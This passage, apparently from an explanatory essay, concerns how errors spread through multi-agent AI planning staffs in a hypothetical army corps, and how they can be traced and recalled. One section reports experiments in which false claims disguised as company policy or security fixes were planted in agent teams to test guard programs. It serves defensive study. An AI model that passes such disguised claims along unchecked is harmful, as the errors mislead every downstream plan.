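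Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, who supported N-version programming, objected that the problem was too small, the student programmers' methods too casual, and the testing inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which they had published failure rates. They added that the UCLA experiments hadn't tested for independence, and that the team behind a NASA study of 20 programs, which included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis of independence.

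They had never claimed the method was useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed about 4 times in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They drew the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

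Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting it.

The corps order serves as the common specification for a division and a brigade. If a passage in it is ambiguous or needs difficult reasoning, separate staffs using separate models may still both get it wrong. Agreement between two headquarters on such a passage is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than agreement on an easy one.

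### The case for one model

Using a single model helps an army because agents that share it are more likely to use the same formats and to mean the same thing by "delay" or "block". With several models, a word's meaning can change at each handover. If mixing models added a 1 percent chance of misreading on each of the 12 links in the example corps, the chance of at least one new error would be 11 percent.

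For a rough comparison of the two risks, suppose the corps has a 5 percent chance of making an error, and an error that nobody catches ends up in all 13 plans. Replacing twelve independent readers with the shared model in the first example then adds an average of 0.28 affected plans. If nobody catches the new misreadings either, a division's misreading affects four plans and a brigade's affects one, for an average of 0.21 affected plans. The averages are close, and real models are far from independent, so mixing models could easily do more harm than good by this measure. Mixing looks better if the main worry is an error that reaches every headquarters at once.

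A common model also makes a known fault easier to fix. If the model tends to drop the word "assumed", engineers can change its instructions, test the change once and send it to every headquarters. With four models, they would have to change and test each one separately. But a bad update to a common model would also reach every headquarters, so it would be sensible to try each update at a few headquarters first.

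Finally, every headquarters can use the best model available. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a majority vote of 15 models. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against mixed models than they seem, because a headquarters doesn't have to decide by vote. On the Colombian questions, at least one model was right 98.4 percent of the time. If one agent objects to the bridge limit, an engineer can check it and catch an error that the other eleven agents missed. However, somebody also has to check the false alarms.

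An army that used several models would still need some uniformity to compare their work. Knight and Leveson pointed out that programs must produce the same intermediate results before a computer can compare them, and that this requirement makes their designs more alike. Common map formats and task terms would probably make plans more alike too, but an army would find it hard to work without them.

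### What an independent reader costs

The twelve-reader example shows roughly what different additions could achieve. In the table, each model always misses half of all errors, and each agent has a 0.4 probability of catching any other error.

| Readers of the corps order | Chance that at least one catches an error |
|---|---|
| Twelve agents on one model | 50% |
| Thirteen agents on one model | 50% |
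| Six agents on each of two models, where the second also misses 80% of what the first can't see | 59% |
| Six agents on each of two models with unrelated blind spots | 73% |
| Twelve agents on one model, plus an independent reader who catches half of all errors | 75% |

A second model probably gives a gain closer to 59 percent than to 73, since strong models share so many errors. Two studies offer some direct evidence that a second model helps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checks by a model from a different family improved results more than self-checks did. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model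 found 57 percent.

The second reviewer in Song's experiment may simply have been better at reviewing, and a cheaper reviewer from another developer did no better than the original model. An army would therefore have to pay for a second strong model, approve it for secret networks, and test it after every update. Using the second model only to review orders could save money and would also avoid most of the translation problems.

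Different evidence can catch errors that no model could find by reading the order. Attaching an engineer's note may take almost no effort, although it uses bandwidth and some sources are too secret to send to a brigade. New evidence takes more effort to collect. A drone flight over the bridge takes time, uses an aircraft that other staff officers want, and may reveal to the enemy where the corps plans to cross.

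People probably have more varied weaknesses than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. Staff officers may be more alike than those forecasters because they attend the same schools and learn the same doctrine. The students in the 1986 experiment also had many faults in common, even though they didn't use a shared model.

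A human reader does not reliably catch missing information either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented claim. An officer who sees only "Class 100" is in much the same position as the agents.

Officers' time is the scarcest of these resources. If one officer at each of the twelve headquarters spent half an hour checking the crossing-site list, that would be six hours of staff work for a single product. An engineer at corps could compare the list with the original notes in perhaps half an hour, before any of the twelve received it.

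## How an error can be traced and recalled across headquarters

At hour 24 of the river operation, the corps sends its divisions the corrected load class for the highway bridge. The correction changes one number on one list, but by then the old number may have affected any of the 13 plans, including some that never mention the bridge.

A company that recalls a faulty car part has to know which factory made it, which cars contain it, who owns them, and which owners have had the repair. A corps that wants to withdraw a false claim needs to know much the same things:

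1. where the claim came from
2. which products depend on it
3. who holds those products
4. whether each holder has revised them.

The corps could keep this information in a table. At hour 26, part of it might look like this:

| Row | Product | Rests on | Holders | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers' note, "Assumed Class 100" | Road records | Corps engineers | Replaced by Class 40 estimate |
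| 2 | Crossing-site list | Row 1 | Corps, all divisions | Version 2 issued |
| 3 | Corps concept for the crossing | Row 2 | Corps, all divisions | Revised |
| 4 | Bridging company's task | Row 3 | Bridging company | New task sent, no reply |
| 5 | 1st Division's plan for the far bank | Rows 2, 3 | 1st Division, its brigades | Under revision |
| 6 | Lead brigade's crossing timetable | Row 5 | Lead brigade, tank battalion | Old version in use |
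| 7 | 3rd Division's march timetable | Row 3 | 3rd Division, its brigades | Under revision |
| 8 | 2nd Division's ammunition plan | Row 3 | 2nd Division | Old version in use |
| 9 | Estimate of enemy armor | Drone reports | All headquarters | Not affected |

To recall the figure, a staff officer starts at row 1 and follows the links forward to rows 2 through 8. A text search for "Class 100" would miss several of these rows. The 2nd Division's ammunition plan, for example, depends on how long the crossing takes and contains nothing about the bridge. A link means only that somebody should recheck the product, and the 2nd Division may find that it has enough ammunition anyway.

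Staff can also follow the links backward, even before anyone suspects an error. An officer in the lead brigade who doubts the timetable can go from row 6 to row 5, then to row 2 and the engineers' note, and learn that nobody has inspected the bridge.

### Truth maintenance systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built programs called truth maintenance systems that keep such records automatically. These programs store the reasons for each statement in a database and identify which statements to withdraw when a reason fails. Despite their name, they can't determine whether a statement is true.

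*Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) lists three basic tasks for a truth maintenance system: find the statements that a given statement rests on, find everything that follows from a given assumption, and delete a statement along with everything derived from it. An early motive for these systems was to save time. Suppose a database holds 100 statements and the 101st reveals a contradiction. Without a record of how statements were derived, a program might withdraw the 100th statement, try again, then withdraw the 99th, and so on. With that record, it can go straight to the statements that produced the contradiction. A staff that checked its orders from newest to oldest would be just as slow to find the bridge error, which was 18 hours old when the engineer noticed it.

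In the kind of system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, each derived statement has one or more "justifications", and the program labels it "in" or "out". When the program withdraws an assumption, it follows the links forward and labels each dependent statement "out", unless that statement has another justification. The 3rd Division might have chosen its northern road both because it leads to the highway bridge and because the southern road is flooded. If either reason is enough by itself, the choice stands when the other is recalled.

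This rule can fail if the reasons are circular. If a corps planner counts the 1st Division's copy of "Class 100" as a second source, the two copies seem to justify each other even after the engineers have withdrawn their note.

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, took a different approach, which avoids this problem. The program labels each statement with the sets of basic assumptions that support it. A statement holds as long as the staff still accepts every assumption in at least one of its sets. Take three assumptions:

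- *A*: the highway bridge is Class 100.
- *B*: the enemy leaves the bridge standing.
- *C*: the bridging company can build a crossing in time.

"Tanks can cross the river" has the label {*A*, *B*} or {*C*}, so it remains supported without *A* if the staff still accepts *C*. "The tank battalion crosses at the highway bridge" has only the label {*A*, *B*}, so it loses its support without *A*. The two circular copies of the load class also lose their support, because both have the label {*A*}.

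The labels let a program work with rival assumptions side by side, so a corps could keep one plan for a strong bridge and another for a weak one. But the labels don't show the intermediate steps. A corps would want the justifications as well, because it has to contact whoever holds the products from those steps.

A contradiction narrows the error to a few statements but doesn't show which one is wrong. Shapiro calls this choice "much less clear" and describes one system that shows the candidates to the user. Theorists of belief revision have proposed losing as little information as possible, which would mean withdrawing the statement with the fewest dependents. That rule would be dangerous for a corps. Seven products in the table depend on the engineers' note and none yet on the new drone photograph, so the corps would keep the note and discard the photograph.

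### Why orders are harder than databases

A truth maintenance system receives the reason for each conclusion from the program that drew the conclusion. Orders, however, are prose, and staffs rarely write down which line led to which decision.

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted truth maintenance to the written memories of AI agents. Their program marks each memory as active, needing verification, useful only as history, or superseded. They tested it on 100 cases, each with six memories and one new fact that replaced one memory and cast doubt on two others. The program answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90 percent for the best of five other methods. However, the researchers supplied the links between memories themselves, and they call working out such links from raw text an unsolved problem.

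The whole gap came from questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true. A corps example is "When should the tanks reach the highway bridge?", where a good answer has to begin by correcting the question. Following the links to dependent memories mattered less. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance. The researchers point out that with only six memories, the model usually saw the new fact alongside the ones it affected. A brigade agent with hundreds of pages of orders often wouldn't see them together, so the links could matter more there.

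Incomplete records are a bigger worry. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which describes a similar system for conversations, proves that withdrawing a premise removes exactly that premise and whatever is recorded as depending on it, so any unrecorded dependents stay. If staffs have a 90 percent chance of recording each link, a recall has only a 73 percent chance of finding the 3rd Division's march timetable, which is three links away from the engineers' note.

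An agent or officer can record a link most easily while writing the product, with the source still open. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents that recorded what each verdict rested on were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything, and needed 37 percent fewer checks. This was true only to the extent that they had written the reasons down.

For older orders without links, a staff could use the two-step method in *TRACE* (2026). A scanner first proposes many pairs of old statements and new observations that might conflict. A second check tests whether the old statement can still hold. In the paper's example, a new destination can cancel a recommendation tied to the old one, but a later conversation about trains doesn't cancel an itinerary.

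### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between agents and tracks the claims in their messages:

1. It splits each message into single claims that someone could check separately.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. If a claim follows from them, it passes. If it contradicts them, the program blocks the message and returns the claim to its sender with the conflicting evidence.
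3. If a claim does neither, the program treats it as uncertain. It either forwards the claim with a tag or checks it against outside evidence.
4. It records each claim's source, time and links to other claims, so that an auditor can later trace an error to its origin.

The program has three settings. "Speed" tags uncertain claims without checking them, "Balanced" checks only those from agents in central roles, and "Strict" checks them all. The researchers planted false claims in three teams of agents and compared the program with agents that reviewed their own messages, with a guard that judged whole messages, and with a guard that controlled which agent could pass work to which.

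| Method | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The two guards kept many errors out, but usually by ruining the task. Blocking errors is not enough to show that a guard works, because a headquarters could also avoid every error in its orders by not issuing any.

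The 89 percent for Speed is an average, and some results were much worse. In the team built with LangGraph, Speed kept the error out only 58 percent of the time when the false claim was disguised as company policy. When the claim was disguised as an urgent security fix, all three settings kept it out 77 percent of the time, so the extra checking made no difference. The averages also include an easy version of the test, in which the false claim was not disguised. Even in teams with no protection, undisguised claims seldom reached the final result, while claims disguised as policy did so in at least 85 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. A mistake in a signed corps order is more like the disguised claims.

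Blocking was essential. With screening but no blocking, only 3 percent of runs ended without the error, and the program still used about 35,000 tokens per run. A staff that flags a doubtful bridge figure but sends the order anyway may gain just as little.

A division with 16 hours to plan can easily spare an extra minute or two. Finding a source to check against is harder. The researchers had built a knowledge base for their tasks, but a corps has no such source for a bridge that the enemy holds. The program's best response to "Class 100" would be to tag it as uncertain, which would at least restore the warning that the corps agent dropped.

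### Finding the source and choosing where to check

An error may have begun at a different headquarters from the one with the worst plan. Yu and colleagues tested a way to separate an agent's own faults from those passed to it. They measured how much worse each agent's work was than in a healthy run, then subtracted the decline that earlier agents would explain. The agent with the largest remainder was the likely source.

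Suppose reviewers score the decline as 0.5 for the corps list, 0.6 for the 1st Division's plan and 0.9 for the lead brigade's timetable. If each decline carries over in full to the next headquarters, the corps added 0.5, the division 0.1 and the brigade 0.3. The corps is therefore the likely source, even though the brigade's timetable has the highest score.

When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method found it 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for choosing the agent whose own work changed most. In another test, they disabled one or two agents and then restored the instructions of at most one. Accuracy rose from about 17 to 31 percent, almost the 32 percent of an undamaged team. But a disabled agent returns a placeholder instead of an answer, which is much easier to spot than a wrong but plausible bridge figure. A corps would also need a substitute for the healthy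 run, perhaps the previous version of each product.

Yu and colleagues also tested which agents should receive evidence. They retrieved documents for each question and gave them to no agents, to the first agents in the workflow, to every agent, or to one agent chosen in advance with their model. On average, giving the documents to the chosen agent raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over giving them to none, and used 16 percent more tokens.

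It also used 55 to 60 percent of the tokens needed to give everyone the documents. Compared with informing everyone, accuracy was 2 points lower for the 9-billion-parameter model and 4 points higher for the 122-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model lost more than 2 points. With all three models, giving the evidence to the chosen agent worked better than giving it to the first agents.

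This is some evidence against checking corps products first. But nobody had planted errors in these runs, and each team produced only one answer, which a well-informed agent near the end could still correct. By contrast, an engineer who corrects one brigade's timetable fixes only one of 13 plans. Because corps errors reach more plans, checking one corps product does about as much good as checking three division products or 11 brigade products. This assumes that the inheritance rate is 0.9 and that checks at every level take equally long and catch the same share of errors.

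The results for Balanced also support this order. By concentrating on central agents, it came within a percentage point of Strict while using 54 percent of the tokens. In the bridge example, this means comparing the crossing-site list with the engineers' notes, which takes half an hour. The divisions would still need some checks of their own.

### Marks, version numbers and receipts

A recall is easier if the orders already show what is uncertain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models preserve stated uncertainty when they paraphrase. Its sentences from X-ray reports are the closest match to the engineers' note, because each concerns one patient and the model knows nothing else about that patient. Five models changed the stated certainty in 24 to 38 percent of their paraphrases, and four raised it more often than they lowered it. With Claude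 Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences that had become more certain rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five.

The researchers had deliberately included many sentences with words like "suggests". When models rewrote or summarized whole X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 percent of the statements. Larger models weren't consistently better. In a test on scientific findings, instructions that included preserving certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40 percent of the rewrites still changed it.

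Asking an agent to keep the word "assumed" is therefore not enough. A separate status field would be safer, provided that ordinary software copies it unchanged. Each important assumption could also have a number, much like de Kleer's labels. The brigade's order might then read "Tank battalion crosses at the highway bridge (A14)". That line no longer gives the load class, but anyone can look up A14. No experiment has tested this with orders. Marking a list of 30 crossing sites would take an engineer ten minutes at 20 seconds per entry.

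Version numbers take even less work, and some evidence supports keeping old versions. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a method in which a language model overwrote outdated memories. It answered 42 percent of questions about the past correctly, while their own program, which kept the old text, answered all of them correctly. A corps needs that history to find out who used the bad figure. If the bridging company's task cites version 1 of the crossing-site list, the company needs a correction. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) also recommends keeping each claim's source and reason, along with any unresolved checks.

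The corps then has to get the correction to every headquarters that holds the list. It knows that three divisions received the list but may not know which brigades copied it, so each division has to pass the correction on and report back. In the bridge case, seven headquarters besides corps need to change something. If there is a 90 percent chance at each link that the correction arrives and the plan is revised, the chance that all seven revise their plans is 48 percent. If every sender requires a report confirming that the staff has revised the plan, and tries once more when none arrives, each link could succeed 99 percent of the time, and the chance for all seven rises to 93 percent. This takes 14 short messages, plus any repeats.

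### When the confirmed claim is wrong

A record of confirmed claims can also prevent an error from being corrected. If the program that Xie and colleagues built had wrongly confirmed "Class 100", it would block a brigade engineer's report of Class 40 and send it back to her to rewrite. In their tests, they planted false claims in messages but did not alter the confirmed claims, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

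The step that checks whether a claim follows from confirmed ones makes mistakes. In a small test against human judgments, one in five of the claims it passed didn't follow. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 claims, of which it passed five. Such a program could easily pass "Class 100" as following from "Assumed Class 100" and so mark the engineers' guess as confirmed.

A corps could reduce this risk by requiring each confirmation to state who observed what, and when. A commander's signature would not count, because it shows approval of the plan and is not evidence of a bridge's strength. When a new report contradicts a confirmed claim, the program could withhold that claim, release the rest of the order, and send an engineer the evidence for and against it. Some of these contradictions will be false alarms, and checking each one will take some of the engineer's time.

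### When the corps can't reach a headquarters

Sending a correction twice helps little if a brigade has no working radio for six hours, so the 93 percent above is too optimistic for a real battle. The corps can prepare by giving important assumptions an expiry time and a fallback. Entry A14 might read: "Assumed Class 100. If not confirmed by hour 64, use the floating bridge." If the tanks are due at hour 74, the bridging company has ten hours, six to drive back and four to build a crossing. The company and the brigade have the same entry, so both can switch to the fallback without hearing from anyone.

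The drawback is that a lost confirmation looks the same as a failed assumption. If the highway bridge is strong enough but the message confirming it is lost, the tanks may wait for a floating bridge they don't need. A corps should probably set expiry times only for assumptions that could stop the operation if wrong.

When the brigade regains contact, it should compare its version numbers with the current ones before sending its plan up to division. Otherwise the plan could reintroduce the old "Class 100".
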